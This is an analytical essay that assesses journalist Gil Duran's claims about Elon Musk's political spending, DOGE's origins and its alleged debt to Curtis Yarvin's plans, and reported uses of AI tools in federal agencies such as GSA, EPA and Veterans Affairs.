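# Gil Duran on Elon Musk, DOGE and tech power in government

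## Duran's account of Musk's turn to Trump

Gil Duran is a Californian journalist and former Democratic communications aide who writes about the politics of Silicon Valley's richest founders and investors. He argues that Elon Musk's support for Donald Trump in 2024, and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) that Musk led in 2025, were part of a wider effort by tech billionaires to take over the American state and escape democratic control. He makes this case in his newsletter, The Nerd Reich, and in a book published in August 2026, *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*. The book and his recent bylines spell his name Durán.

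Duran started as a reporter at the San Jose Mercury News in 1998. He then spent 15 years in California politics working for Dianne Feinstein, Jerry Brown and Kamala Harris, according to Fresh Air's public radio interview *'The Nerd Reich' tracks the 'unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics'*, though he told Thor Benson it was 17 years in *It's all AI and bots and space travel*. In 2018 he returned to newspapers to run the opinion pages of the Sacramento Bee and later the San Francisco Examiner, then went independent. *Nerd Reich Redux with Gil Durán* (Troy, 2026) notes that his book entered the New York Times bestseller list at number three. In April 2026, X, the social network that Musk owns, banned him permanently. Duran attributes the ban to his post a day earlier, which summed up a manifesto from the data company Palantir as "TLDR: fascism".

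Duran works mainly from what his subjects have published or said on stage. "None of my book came from secret documents," he told Fresh Air. He asked the men he writes about for interviews and most did not answer, though Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with a chief executive who has a monarch's powers, sent him a string of long emails. The great strength of this evidence is that anyone can check it. But an essay or a speech shows what a man was willing to defend in public, while the timing, the cost and the expected return are at least as important in explaining why he wrote a particular cheque in a particular year.

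### Musk in 2024 and the creation of DOGE

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, launched a political action committee called America PAC in May 2024 to help Trump and gave it more than $70 million over the summer, as Fortune (2024) reported from campaign filings. He endorsed Trump in July, after a gunman opened fire at a Trump rally. The committee focused on getting voters to the polls in swing states, and Musk was its only donor that quarter, according to a second report in Fortune (2024). Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, put his total for the election above $290 million. Barrett (2026), in *Thinking About the 'Tech Fascists' and What to Do About Them*, puts it at $291 million or more, enough to make Musk the top Republican donor of the cycle, and adds that observers expect him to give another $100 million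 for the 2026 midterms.

During the campaign, Trump promised a task force under Musk to audit the whole federal government. On 12 November 2024 he named it and its two leaders, Musk and the former presidential candidate Vivek Ramaswamy, and described it as an outside advisory committee, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Instead, on 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14158, which renamed an existing technology office, the U.S. Digital Service, as the U.S. DOGE Service and made it a free-standing part of the Executive Office of the President. The order also created a temporary organization inside that office, due to end on 4 July 2026, and required agency heads to set up DOGE teams of at least four people each. The details of the order come from GAO's *DOGE* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office.

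Accounts of Musk's role conflicted. In February 2025 a White House official stated in a court filing that Musk worked for the White House and was neither DOGE's administrator nor one of its employees, as Fortune (2025) reported. The same month, Trump publicly called him the leader of the effort. GAO later tried to establish what post he had held, but the Executive Office of the President did not supply the records and Musk did not answer two letters. He served as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days in a year, and left in May 2025. Ramaswamy had left DOGE almost immediately.

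DOGE faded well before its expiry date. By November 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, was saying that it "doesn't exist", but that its principles lived on. Bogardus and Waldman (2026), in *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*, compare DOGE's claimed savings of $215 billion with the $2 trillion once promised and an annual federal budget of about $7 trillion. On the expiry date DOGE announced that its "formal mission" had ended, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). Only the temporary organization expired. The order sets no end date for the U.S. DOGE Service, whose acting administrator said in June 2026 that it was largely carrying on the old Digital Service's work. Several DOGE veterans have moved to another White House unit, the National Design Studio, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to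 be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) describes others still in government after the deadline.

### Duran's coverage in 2024

Duran's interest in Musk grew out of San Francisco city politics. During the recall elections of 2021 and 2022, he saw tech investors putting large sums into local fights and could not work out why. The New Republic accepted his pitch, which grew into a five-part series. His February 2024 article for the magazine, *The Tech Plutocrats Dreaming of a Right-Wing San Francisco*, is mostly about Garry Tan, chief executive of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Tan and other tech figures had promised up to $15 million for the city's elections.

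Tan treated Musk's Twitter as a model. He told a conference in 2023 that "we have parallel media now with Elon's Twitter", and he wanted to build parallel schools, unions and nonprofits as well. Duran concluded that Musk "didn't buy Twitter to make money" and that the aim was to replace an existing institution with a version under friendly control. The support for this is thin. Tan's boast shows how an admirer saw the purchase. Duran also cites the company's reported 72 percent loss of value, but that is weak evidence of what Musk expected when he bought it.

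The New Republic then interviewed Duran about Musk's posts on X, including some that endorsed the idea that migration is a deliberately engineered invasion. In its introduction to *Elon Musk's Unhinged Pro-MAGA Tweets Expose Tech Oligarchy's Dark Side*, the magazine calls this outlook "reactionary tech authoritarianism". Duran's own *Tech Authoritarians of San Francisco* (2024), from the same weeks, describes "Silicon Valley's big shift toward authoritarian politics". By 2026, however, he was calling the same events an unmasking, which means that the politics had been there all along rather than resulting from a change of mind or of interest.

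Another article in the series, The New Republic's *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of "Blues"*, describes a strategy the investor Balaji Srinivasan proposed on a podcast in 2023. He wanted a "gray tribe" of tech people to join the Republican reds and drive the Democratic blues out of San Francisco. Duran came to think the same alliance had formed nationally behind Trump. He points to a 2024 conference in the city where people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, shared a stage with venture capitalists. The conference is decent evidence that a coalition was forming openly, but it doesn't show why Musk joined.

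Duran addressed those reasons in July 2024, a week after Trump chose J.D. Vance as his running mate. The New Republic's *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* traces Vance's career through the investor Peter Thiel, who spent $15 million on his Senate race, and through Yarvin's influence on both men. Duran wrote that taxes and regulation were "only part of the story". Men like Thiel and Musk "already have money. Now they want power". This underrates the financial motive, since a man whose fortune is in companies the government regulates and pays still has a great deal to gain or lose from who governs. Duran also wrote that Musk would be giving $45 million a month. The filings show that he gave less at first, a little over $70 million for the whole summer, but that his final total was more than that monthly rate would have produced by November.

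Duran put the point more strongly that month in his newsletter, The Nerd Reich (2024). He wrote that the billionaires' interest was "mainly ideological, not economic" and that anyone who thought otherwise had not done the reading. But a few paragraphs earlier he had allowed that dislike of taxes and regulation "may be the root of their alliance", with many branches. If it is the root, the newspaper analysts he was criticizing had most of the explanation right.

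### "Destruction of Government by Elon"

On 10 December 2024, when DOGE had been announced but did not yet exist, Duran and the linguist George Lakoff released a seven-minute episode about its name, FrameLab's *Destruction of Government by Elon (DOGE)* (2024). The two co-host FrameLab, a newsletter and podcast about political language.

Framing is the use of words and metaphors to settle how people see an issue before any argument begins. "Efficiency" suggests the same public service for less money, so anyone who attacks a department of efficiency seems to be defending waste and has to repeat the flattering word. In a passage quoted in WPSU's *Call Me Daddy* (2026), Duran said that political metaphors "often establish a moral point of view". He and Lakoff favour replacing the other side's words with new ones. "Destruction of Government by Elon" keeps the initials DOGE, so readers still recognise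 the department but hear a different description of it.

Duran gave three objections to the name, which he reprinted in The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk's Destruction of Government Experiment (DOGE)* (2024). First, it was false to call DOGE a department because it was not an official one. Second, its goal was to eliminate large parts of government, while efficiency means making something work better. Third, the name came from an internet meme about a Shiba Inu that had also become a cryptocurrency. This turned a deadly serious matter into a joke, and journalists had no duty to join in.

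Duran was right on the first point, and people with other politics agreed. In *Pay Attention to the Words Elon Musk Uses with DOGE*, a commentary for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Gelinas called three of the four words in the name "purposeful illusions". Duran's second point, a forecast about DOGE's purpose made six weeks before Trump signed the order, has held up in part. Don Kettl, a scholar of public administration, told Bogardus and Waldman that earlier reform drives had tried to improve the government's work and this one "focused solely on cutting". Ron Sanders, a former federal personnel official, saw roughly the usual result of such commissions, which is fewer civil servants. Cutting without rebuilding is a good reason to distrust the word "efficiency", but it doesn't show that anyone set out to destroy government, as the new name assumes.

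*To Use Their Language Is to Endorse Their Lies*, in Meditations in Emergency, makes a similar case against official vocabulary, drawing a comparison with "enhanced interrogation", the Bush administration's term for torture. Duran's proposal goes wrong as journalism because "Destruction of Government by Elon" is a slogan, whereas "torture" was already the plain word for the practice. The slogan also leaves out the president who signed the orders. A reporter can correct the official name without taking up a hostile one. The Christian Science Monitor told its readers that DOGE "is not really a 'department' at all" and went on using the acronym.

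Duran's objections to the name "DOGE" inform readers, but using his replacement for it is campaigning. He would probably answer that repeating Musk's name for the project is campaigning for Musk, and he would have a point. Still, readers who want to follow the lawsuits and executive orders need the name that appears in them. Duran seems to have found the same, since he was saying "DOGE" himself by the time he was promoting his book.

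### Ideology or money

Duran has come to believe that Trump's return let Silicon Valley stop hiding its politics. "I think we were witnessing the unmasking of Silicon Valley's true politics," he told Fresh Air. He traces those politics to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted digital money and automation would break up nation states and leave a wealthy "cognitive elite" in charge. Thiel has credited the book as one of his reasons for starting PayPal. *Elon Musk Has Always Been Like This. So Has Silicon Valley*, an essay by another writer published in The New Republic in November 2024, also presented Musk's turn to Trump as an unmasking. But much of its evidence concerns the region's history, such as eugenics research at Stanford in the early twentieth century, and does little to show what Musk believed before he bought Twitter.

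The rival explanation starts from interest rates. An essay in the magazine Compact discusses Duran's book alongside Jacob Silverman's *Gilded Rage: Elon Musk and the Radicalization of Silicon Valley*. After the 2008 financial crisis, rates stayed close to zero for years and money poured into venture capital. Founders became very rich, some of them from companies that had no workable business, and came to see themselves as saviours. When inflation surged during the pandemic era, rates rose and the easy money stopped. In Silverman's account, firms that had relied on it now needed help from government policy, and Trump "for a fee, would give them virtually anything they wanted".

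Silverman's version accounts for the timing. If tech leaders' true politics had been in place since 1997, Duran still has to explain why so many showed them in 2024 and hardly any did in 2016, when 80 percent of the tech chief executives in Compact's figures gave to Hillary Clinton and her allied committees. He answers that the industry's Democratic years were "mostly self-interest", because Democratic presidents held power and handed out contracts. That may well be so, but it weakens his case. If donors courted Obama for his contracts, they could court Trump for the same reason, and the donations alone don't show which party they sincerely supported.

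The claim is also too broad to apply to Silicon Valley as a whole. Shortly before the 2024 election, a writer in The New York Review of Books described Trumpism as still "a minority tendency within the tech patriciate" and noted that eight of the top twenty contributors to Biden's campaign had come from the Valley. The writer acknowledged that right-wing ideas had been gaining ground there. Duran's case is much stronger for a handful of men who said anti-democratic things when they had nothing to gain from it. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and the outcry forced him to explain himself.

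Duran's and Silverman's accounts overlap more than Duran's sharper sentences suggest. In his book, as quoted in Compact, Duran claims that the embrace of Trump "wasn't just about money". Talking to Troy in October 2026, he described a closed loop in which crypto billions flow to the Trump family while federal contracts flow back to Palantir, Musk's companies and the AI firms. He also said that tech money is buying both parties. These claims fit Silverman's account, but Duran sees the money as a means to rule, while Silverman sees influence over government as a means to stay rich.

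For Musk, the evidence leans toward Silverman's side, though cheap venture money probably isn't the main reason. Compact's reviewer draws on *Muskism*, by the historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff, who argue that Musk, unlike Thiel, never wanted to get away from governments. He built his companies on public contracts and then made the state depend on them. Someone in that position has a strong reason to spend $290 million on an election, whatever he believes about democracy. Musk's later regrets also concerned his businesses. Asked about DOGE on a podcast in December 2025, he said he would rather have worked at his companies, and then "they wouldn't have been burning the cars", meaning the Teslas that protesters had attacked. That is only one remark, made after the event. Still, Duran's evidence of long-held belief is strongest for Thiel, who by the Compact reviewer's account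 stayed out of the 2024 campaign, and weakest for Musk, who paid for much of it.

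## The claim that DOGE followed Curtis Yarvin's plan

Duran made his best-known argument in February 2025, about three weeks after DOGE started work. In The Nerd Reich's *'Reboot' Revealed*, he wrote that Musk was following a plan Curtis Yarvin had published years earlier, and that DOGE "is just a rebranded version of RAGE", Yarvin's old plan to get rid of the civil service. This claim matters more than Musk's reasons for backing Trump, because if DOGE's staff were carrying out a published plan to end democracy, the talk of waste and savings was a cover story.

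The argument has four steps:

1. Yarvin published the plan before Trump returned to office.
2. DOGE's actions match the plan.
3. Yarvin's ideas had a route into the government, through Thiel, Vance and wealthy donors.
4. So DOGE was carrying out Yarvin's plan.

A resemblance between Yarvin's plan and DOGE's actions, and a possible route for his ideas to reach DOGE, are not enough to show that DOGE followed the plan. Two programmes can resemble each other because both come from people who dislike bureaucrats. For Yarvin to have influenced DOGE, someone there had to read him and think or act differently as a result. For DOGE to have carried out his plan, its leaders had to adopt his text as their plan and carry it out roughly as he described. Duran does not keep these claims separate. He writes of what Yarvin and Musk "have in common" in one place and of Musk's "reliance on Yarvin's playbook"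 in another.

### RAGE and the butterfly revolution

Yarvin began blogging in 2007 under the name Mencius Moldbug. He calls the universities and the press "the cathedral", and holds that they and the permanent bureaucracy rule America, whoever wins its elections. He was arguing for the forced retirement of federal employees as early as 2008, according to The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings*. He wanted to change the regime, not to save money, and thought nine in ten civil servants would happily leave if they kept their full pay.

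In 2012 Yarvin named his plan Retire All Government Employees and said that Americans would have to "get over their dictator phobia". Two years later Justine Tunney, a Google engineer, posted a petition with similar demands on the White House website. It called for retiring all government employees on full pensions, handing administration to the tech industry and making Google's executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, "CEO of America". China Heritage's *Contra Trump* reprints Corey Pein's 2014 article about the petition.

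Yarvin gave a fuller version in *The butterfly revolution* (2022), published in his newsletter, Gray Mirror. While out of office, Trump would build a private organization, the "larva", and recruit able people from every important field until it was fit to run those fields. After he won an election, the larva would turn into a butterfly and take over the whole executive branch at once. Trump would be chairman of the board and would pick a CEO, "an experienced executive", in a televised process that ended by inauguration day. He could later fire the CEO. Trump would still appear at photo opportunities but would have no papers to sign. The CEO would govern "without any interference from the Congress or courts", shut most important institutions and replace them with better ones. Yarvin compared the powers he had in mind to those of the Allied occupation authorities in Germany and Japan in 1945.

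Yarvin wrote that Trump should take all this power "completely legally", but his idea of legality was odd, since the president would owe "respect" to laws and court rulings without having to obey them. The president would also call his supporters into the streets if institutions resisted. Yarvin wrote that none of this would happen, because the real Trump would never have the nerve. Duran acknowledges that Yarvin presented it as an unlikely scenario, but rightly gives the disclaimer little weight, since Yarvin added that he believed someone should do it. The first step of the argument holds, because a scheme for an unelected executive to take over the federal government was on the internet almost three years before DOGE existed.

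### Duran's five points

Duran summed up the match between the scheme and Musk's first weeks in five pairs.

| Duran's heading | Yarvin's plan | Musk's actions, in Duran's account |
|---|---|---|
| Install a CEO-dictator | Trump appoints a CEO who bypasses Congress and the courts | Musk acts as an unelected federal CEO while Trump stays in the background |
| Purge the bureaucracy | Fire career civil servants and replace them with loyalists | DOGE guts teams, demands mass resignations and locks staff out of offices |
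| Build a loyalist army | Recruit an "ideologically trained" force | Musk surrounds himself with young, inexperienced loyalists |
| Dismantle democratic institutions | Move power from agencies, courts and Congress to the executive | Musk plays down legal oversight and dismantles agencies |
| Seize media and information control | Take over journalism, academia and social media | Musk buys Twitter, fires journalists and spreads propaganda |

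DOGE came closest to Yarvin's plan in its purge of career officials. Yarvin wanted them gone at once, and DOGE forced thousands out within months. But Yarvin would have paid them generously to leave and then built a stronger government without them, while DOGE advertised its savings, an emphasis Yarvin disliked.

Musk's role resembled that of Yarvin's CEO-dictator in form but not in scope. Musk was an unelected businessman with extraordinary reach across the agencies, and Duran's description of him must have seemed apt to many federal employees in February 2025. But in Yarvin's plan the CEO, not the president, makes every decision. Trump signed the orders himself and followed his own instincts on tariffs, a policy Yarvin thought the administration was carrying out badly. Musk's post was temporary, and he had left by the end of May.

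Duran partly concedes that DOGE doesn't fit Yarvin's idea of a loyalist army. Yarvin wanted a large force of trained people who could "perform the real functions of the old" regime and do it better. Musk's chief lieutenants, as Wired reported and Duran repeated, were very young men with no experience of government. Duran wrote that "Musk appears to have different ideas," but still counted the item as a match. A better parallel is in a passage that he quotes but leaves out of his five points. Yarvin proposed placing people in every agency on temporary appointments, without waiting for Senate confirmation, so that they could learn how it worked. The small DOGE teams that Trump's order placed in the agencies look much like that.

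A text that Duran's post doesn't use is an even closer match to DOGE. The Bulwark notes that in early 2021 Yarvin imagined a revolution led by the "master of not one but two groundbreaking companies", whose "hotshot punks" from the West Coast knew nothing at all about government. This somewhat weakens the objection about inexperienced engineers, but it also shows how easy it is to find a match in Yarvin's writing. He has published scores of very long posts, with a trained elite in one and ignorant punks in another, so a reader could have found a matching passage whichever kind of staff Musk had hired.

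The dismantling of institutions only partly matches Yarvin's plan. Duran says that DOGE took agencies apart "with no plan for their replacement". In the essay that Musk was supposedly following, Yarvin insisted on replacement and promised that his new regime would not carry out a barbaric sack: "Genghis Khan is not in the building!" The point about the media is the weakest of the five. Musk bought Twitter in 2022, before DOGE existed, so the purchase can't be a step that DOGE took, though it may reflect his appetite for influence. He also bought it as a private buyer, whereas Yarvin imagined a new government that would seize or nationalize whatever it needed.

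Duran calls the differences between Yarvin and Musk "minor", but they are large if the plan was the one Yarvin wrote, in which firing people makes way for a more capable state. Duran's description is accurate if the plan was to fire people and ignore objections.

### The route into government

The best evidence of a link came in May 2025, when Jamison and Dwoskin traced Yarvin's connections in the Washington Post article *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*. Yarvin said Thiel's venture capital firm put $250,000 into his start-up, and he once boasted in an email that he had been "coaching Thiel". The investor Marc Andreessen has called Yarvin a friend, and Andreessen's firm was another early backer of the start-up. Andreessen also helped recruit DOGE's staff, according to two people familiar with its formation.

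On a right-wing podcast in 2021, Vance brought up "this guy, Curtis Yarvin", and went on to advise Trump, if he returned to office, to "fire every single mid-level bureaucrat" and the rest of the civil service. Vance said Trump should replace them with "our people" and, if the courts stopped him, dare the chief justice to enforce the ruling. Defense One's *'Fire every single mid-level bureaucrat'* (2024) reported the remark again when Vance joined the ticket, so it was public knowledge before the election.

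Ian Ward, who covers the American right for Politico, debated this with Duran on the public radio programme On Point in July 2024. Duran reproduces the exchange in The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'*. Ward said that men like Yarvin offer theoretical justifications more than policies, and that Vance cites them partly to signal that he belongs to the New Right. That is a fair account of most political name-dropping, but Vance's advice about the civil service was very specific. However, the advice has no connection to DOGE, which Vance didn't run.

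The two anonymous DOGE advisers cited by the Post gave some evidence of that connection. One said it was "an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin". They also said his writings had encouraged some of Musk's lieutenants to see budget cuts as part of a grander ideological project. Duran took this as vindication, writing in The Nerd Reich's *'Yarvin is the brain' behind DOGE, Washington Post reports* (2025) that the Post had "confirmation from Trump administration officials" that Yarvin was DOGE's inspiration.

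Duran's headline comes from the end of a longer remark. The source had first said that it was not as if Andreessen, Musk, Vance and Trump sat round a dinner table at Mar-a-Lago, planned DOGE and decided to put Yarvin's ideas into practice. The source then said, "It's more like, Yarvin is the brain." Duran quotes only the last four words and omits the denial before them. In the full remark, his main source supports the claim that Yarvin had influence but comes close to denying that anyone carried out a plan.

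Yarvin plays down his own part. He said on a podcast that he had never met Musk and added, "I don't think his bodyguards would allow it", as Del Valle reported in *Elon Musk's new DOGE plans are actually old ideas about mass deregulation* (The Verge, November 2024). He had once described Vance as a politician he had "barely even met". The first conversation on record between Yarvin and Musk took place in July 2025, after Musk had left the government. Musk wanted advice on starting his own party, according to The New York Times' *Elon Musk consulted Curtis Yarvin, right-wing thinker, on third party* (2025).

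This doesn't settle the matter, because people can follow books by authors they have never met. It does rule out that Musk got the plan from Yarvin in person, and the Post's article doesn't show that Musk had read the 2022 essay. If the plan reached Musk, it was more likely through his staff. Yarvin told The New York Times in January 2025 that his ideas spread "mostly through the staffers who swim in this very online soup", which agrees with what the two advisers said a few months later.

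### Yarvin's disappointment

In March 2025, six weeks into the new administration, Yarvin gave it a C-minus. His essay "Barbarians and Mandarins" divides Trump's people into newcomers who want to destroy things and Washington insiders who want to run them. Emptywheel's *Yarvin on Trump and His Henchmen* (2025) quotes his view that the second group had "no plan and no endgame". He did admire one manoeuvre, the conversion of the U.S. Digital Service into DOGE. He thought it would be "the gold standard" for years because it made an existing office do something its designers had never expected.

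Talking to the Post, Yarvin compared DOGE to chimpanzees trying to perform Wagner and said that Musk and Trump were acting "on a seat-of-the-pants basis". He said he would have won scientists over with more money and less paperwork, and he saw nothing to gain from alienating them. He answered "I wish" when a critic at Harvard told him that Musk was fulfilling the dream of Yarvin's movement.

In The Nerd Reich's *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (2025), Duran gives three reasons for Yarvin's gloom. Yarvin thinks Musk and Trump are not authoritarian enough. He wants the whole system destroyed and rebuilt but is getting layoffs instead. He is also finding out that revolutionaries make terrible administrators. Duran later added that Yarvin was trying to distance himself from a half-baked idea while still taking credit for it.

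The first of these causes barely weakens Duran's argument, because Yarvin could complain that DOGE stopped too soon even if it was timidly following his plan. The other two weaken it more. Layoffs without rebuilding are a different project from Yarvin's, and improvisation by amateurs is hard to reconcile with the "methodical implementation of a long-planned strategy" that Duran had described in February. He can fairly say that DOGE was a botched attempt at Yarvin's plan, but not also that it was following the plan step by step.

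Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard who debated Yarvin that spring, told the Post that she doubted he was "a reliable witness to his own views". She had "no question" that his work offered a blueprint for DOGE, and she blamed the results on flaws in the theory. She is right that Yarvin had good reason to disown a failing project. Yet his main complaint predated DOGE. He had written in 2022 that the new regime must be able to govern whatever it didn't dismantle.

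Yarvin's verdict got worse as the year went on. In a later essay, he wrote that the administration "has already lost" and had become "too well-integrated with the permanent government", according to Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a 'Tragedy'*. Sellers notes in *In a New Post, Curtis Yarvin Thinks Trump Has Failed* that Yarvin judged an action's success by whether it made all later actions easier, and that by this test even spending cuts were a distraction.

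### Other sources of the purge

Duran had named a different plan seven months before the "Reboot" post. When Ward told him on On Point that these thinkers had no concrete programme, he replied, "I think there is a plan. It's called Project 2025." This was the Heritage Foundation's programme for a second Trump term, which also called for replacing much of the civil service. When Musk fell out with the White House, Duran wrote in The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk's War With White House Tests MAGA-Tech Pact* that the tech right and the religious right agreed on the purge.

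This admission weakens his argument more than he seems to notice. If everyone in the coalition wanted a purge, the purge itself can't show whose plan it followed. McLean and Zingales (2025), in *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*, avoid this problem by saying that Project 2025 "captured" RAGE, as though Heritage had taken the idea from Yarvin. They offer no evidence that it did, and Schedule F is an obvious nearer source. Trump signed that order, which stripped job protections from some federal positions, near the end of his first term. It never took effect, but he signed it before Yarvin wrote about butterflies and before Vance went on the podcast.

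The journalist Max Read writes in *is curtis yarvin influential* that Yarvin's core ideas are "blog-friendly repackagings" of things that have preoccupied conservatives for 40 years, such as executive power, bureaucracy and waste. He also suspects that the influence runs the other way, with Yarvin supplying a justification for the power Thiel already wanted. Ava Kofman, who profiled Yarvin for The New Yorker, rates his influence much higher, but she said on the magazine's podcast *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025) that he gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people. Read wrote before DOGE had done anything and before its advisers spoke to the Post, so he probably underestimates Yarvin's importance, but his point about the age of the ideas still stands.

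Musk also had his own purposes. Del Valle thought DOGE was partly about escaping the safety rules that regulators accuse his companies of breaking. Compact's reviewer writes that if Slobodian and Tarnoff are right that Musk tries to make governments depend on him, DOGE looks like a less successful attempt to absorb federal agencies into the operations of xAI, his artificial intelligence company.

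DOGE is easier to understand as the work of several groups with different aims. Heritage and Trump wanted obedient officials, small-government conservatives wanted fewer officials, Musk wanted agencies that suited his businesses, and some of his young staff wanted to bring down what Yarvin calls the "cathedral". All of them could welcome the same dismissals. The one feature that Project 2025 and older conservatism don't easily explain is the outside chief executive, which Yarvin's essay does seem to have anticipated. But Musk had just paid for so much of Trump's campaign that he hardly needed Yarvin's ideas to get that role.

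Fairly good evidence supports a smaller role for Yarvin. The Bulwark calls it a "permission structure", a set of reasons that let people in Silicon Valley accept cuts and a style of rule they might once have found shocking. Joshua Tait, a historian of conservatism, told the Post that DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, but that Yarvin had spent a good deal of time "creating a justifying framework for it".

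### How a bad idea could be a blueprint

Compact's reviewer says Duran's book treats its subjects' ideas as both ridiculous and a working guide to the present, a criticism that also applies to the "Reboot" argument. Duran says that *The Sovereign Individual* has "zero academic merit", yet that the hopes and fears Thiel took from it "have largely come to pass". He calls Srinivasan's theory of the network state, a country that begins as an online community, "stunningly undercooked", yet says the United States came to resemble one under Trump. The reviewer asks how the ideas, if they are this poor, turned out to be such good predictions or such effective programmes, and doubts that *The Sovereign Individual*'s forecast that nation states would break up has come true. Thiel wrote in 2020 that the biggest development since the book's publication had been the rise of China.

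The best reply open to Duran is that powerful people can act on an unsound idea. Yarvin's theory can be worthless for running a country and still be usable for wrecking one, because firing people takes much less knowledge than replacing them. Duran comes close to saying this in his April 2025 post, where he treats the mess in Washington as proof that rule by a CEO-dictator is inferior to democracy.

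The reply is good and resolves most of the puzzle, but it relies more on the money and offices of the people who held the ideas than on the ideas themselves. A president who wanted officials gone, helped by the richest man in the world, could have done most of what DOGE did without having heard of Yarvin. The reply also fits Yarvin's slogan, RAGE ("retire all government employees"), better than it fits his plan. Anyone can act on the slogan without reading further, and the staff who told the Post about their reading may have needed little more. The plan in the butterfly essay included years of recruitment and a replacement for every institution closed, and nobody in DOGE seems to have tried either.

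## AI tools and federal data in the agencies

In February 2025 Duran suggested that software might replace the officials DOGE was dismissing. In The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Playbook and the AI Coup* he wrote that Musk was using AI as "a weapon of mass destruction against the American government". That sentence is his own, but nearly all the rest of his discussion of AI relays Eryk Salvaggio's *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025), an essay the website Tech Policy Press had published that month.

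By "AI coup" Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, means the transfer of public decisions from elected bodies and civil servants to automated systems that a few people control. He thinks AI's main political use is to supply excuses. Once someone says that AI can do a job, the discussion moves from whether the job should go to how the software would work. He expects events to run in this order:

1. The administration dismisses civil servants, and their knowledge of how the agency works goes with them.
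2. Automated systems take over. They don't have to be good, only plausible enough for long enough to dislodge the people. Whoever writes a system's standing instructions can then change what the agency is for.
3. Choices about spending, which the Constitution gives to Congress, move into these systems. Salvaggio says this would be the first sign that the coup was complete.
4. Officials refuse to explain the outputs, citing security, trade secrets or the mystery of neural networks, so Congress can't check them.
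5. The systems fail, and the companies that built them offer themselves as the only people able to fix the damage. More public work passes into private hands.

Salvaggio wrote his forecast three weeks into Trump's term and said that much of it assumed a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy and an idle Congress. Duran reprinted that caveat but changed the emphasis. Salvaggio calls the process banal and attributes it to collective decisions about how much power to hand to machines, while Duran's opening line presents it as one man's attack. The metaphor is an odd choice for a specialist in political language, because Salvaggio warns about comparing AI to the atomic bomb. He argues that people who think of a technology as a bomb will more readily accept that a small, closed group has to control it.

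### Reports from three agencies

Duran's evidence that the coup had begun was a Washington Post story about the Education Department. Natanson, De Vynck and colleagues reported that DOGE staff had put sensitive data, including personal details of people who manage grants, into AI software. Their sources were two unnamed people with knowledge of the work. The full text, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Elon Musk’s DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*, describes a team using AI to examine every payment the department made, down to travel expenses. The department replied that DOGE's representatives were federal employees with the right clearances and that nothing "inappropriate or nefarious" was going on. It didn't deny the use of AI, so the basic report is probably right.

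The harshest step in the same story apparently did not require AI. According to one of the Post's sources, DOGE's team used training records to put roughly 100 people on paid leave, most of whom had signed up for a single diversity course.

The best evidence that anyone planned to replace people with software is a recording of Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who ran a technology group at the General Services Administration (GSA). He told his staff that a smaller government would still have many programmes to run, which he called a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". This supports the second step in Salvaggio's sequence, at least as an intention, though Shedd was talking about keeping programmes going and not about taking decisions from Congress.

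Shedd's agency, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, soon had a chatbot called GSAi. Wired first reported this, and Nolan (2025) summarised the report for Fortune in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*. About 150 employees tried the chatbot in a February pilot, and about 1,500 had it by March. Work on it had begun months earlier, but DOGE sped up its release. One employee rated it "about as good as an intern". An internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, summarise text and write code, and told staff not to enter personal or non-public information.

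The GSA released its GSAi chatbot just after dismissing more than 1,000 people, which looked bad. beSpacific's *DOGE Has Deployed Its GSAi Custom Chatbot for 1,500 Federal Workers* excerpts a Wired report in which someone asks whether giving everyone AI "legitimizes more layoffs". In FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, however, an agency official said that the chatbot was not for official decisions, was not connected to the agency's stores of knowledge, and would be judged by how many people used it, not by how many jobs it saved. DOGE hoped to use GSAi on contract data later, but the version that staff received was an office aid and is weak evidence for a coup.

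In Reuters' April 2025 report *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, two unnamed people said Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk. A third source said much the same. All three were passing on what others had told them, and Reuters could not confirm that such a system was in use. The EPA later said it was looking at AI to improve its administration but was not using it for personnel decisions with DOGE. It did not directly answer the question about surveillance.

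The monitoring is unproven, but there is better evidence for the warning. One manager reportedly told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do." Such a warning could have silenced people whether or not the monitoring software existed.

### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The best-documented case comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code of a DOGE tool for finding contracts to cancel, along with the contracts it had flagged, and showed both to half a dozen experts. A companion ProPublica article goes through the tool's instructions line by line.

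In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts, of which the VA says it has 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined DOGE's work there on 17 March and finished a first version of the contract-review tool the next day, using AI to help write it. The tool ran on older OpenAI models that the department already had under contract. The first pass extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. The second flagged contracts as "munchable", Lavingia's word for those the department could do without. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, though OpenAI had models that could process more than 50 times as much.

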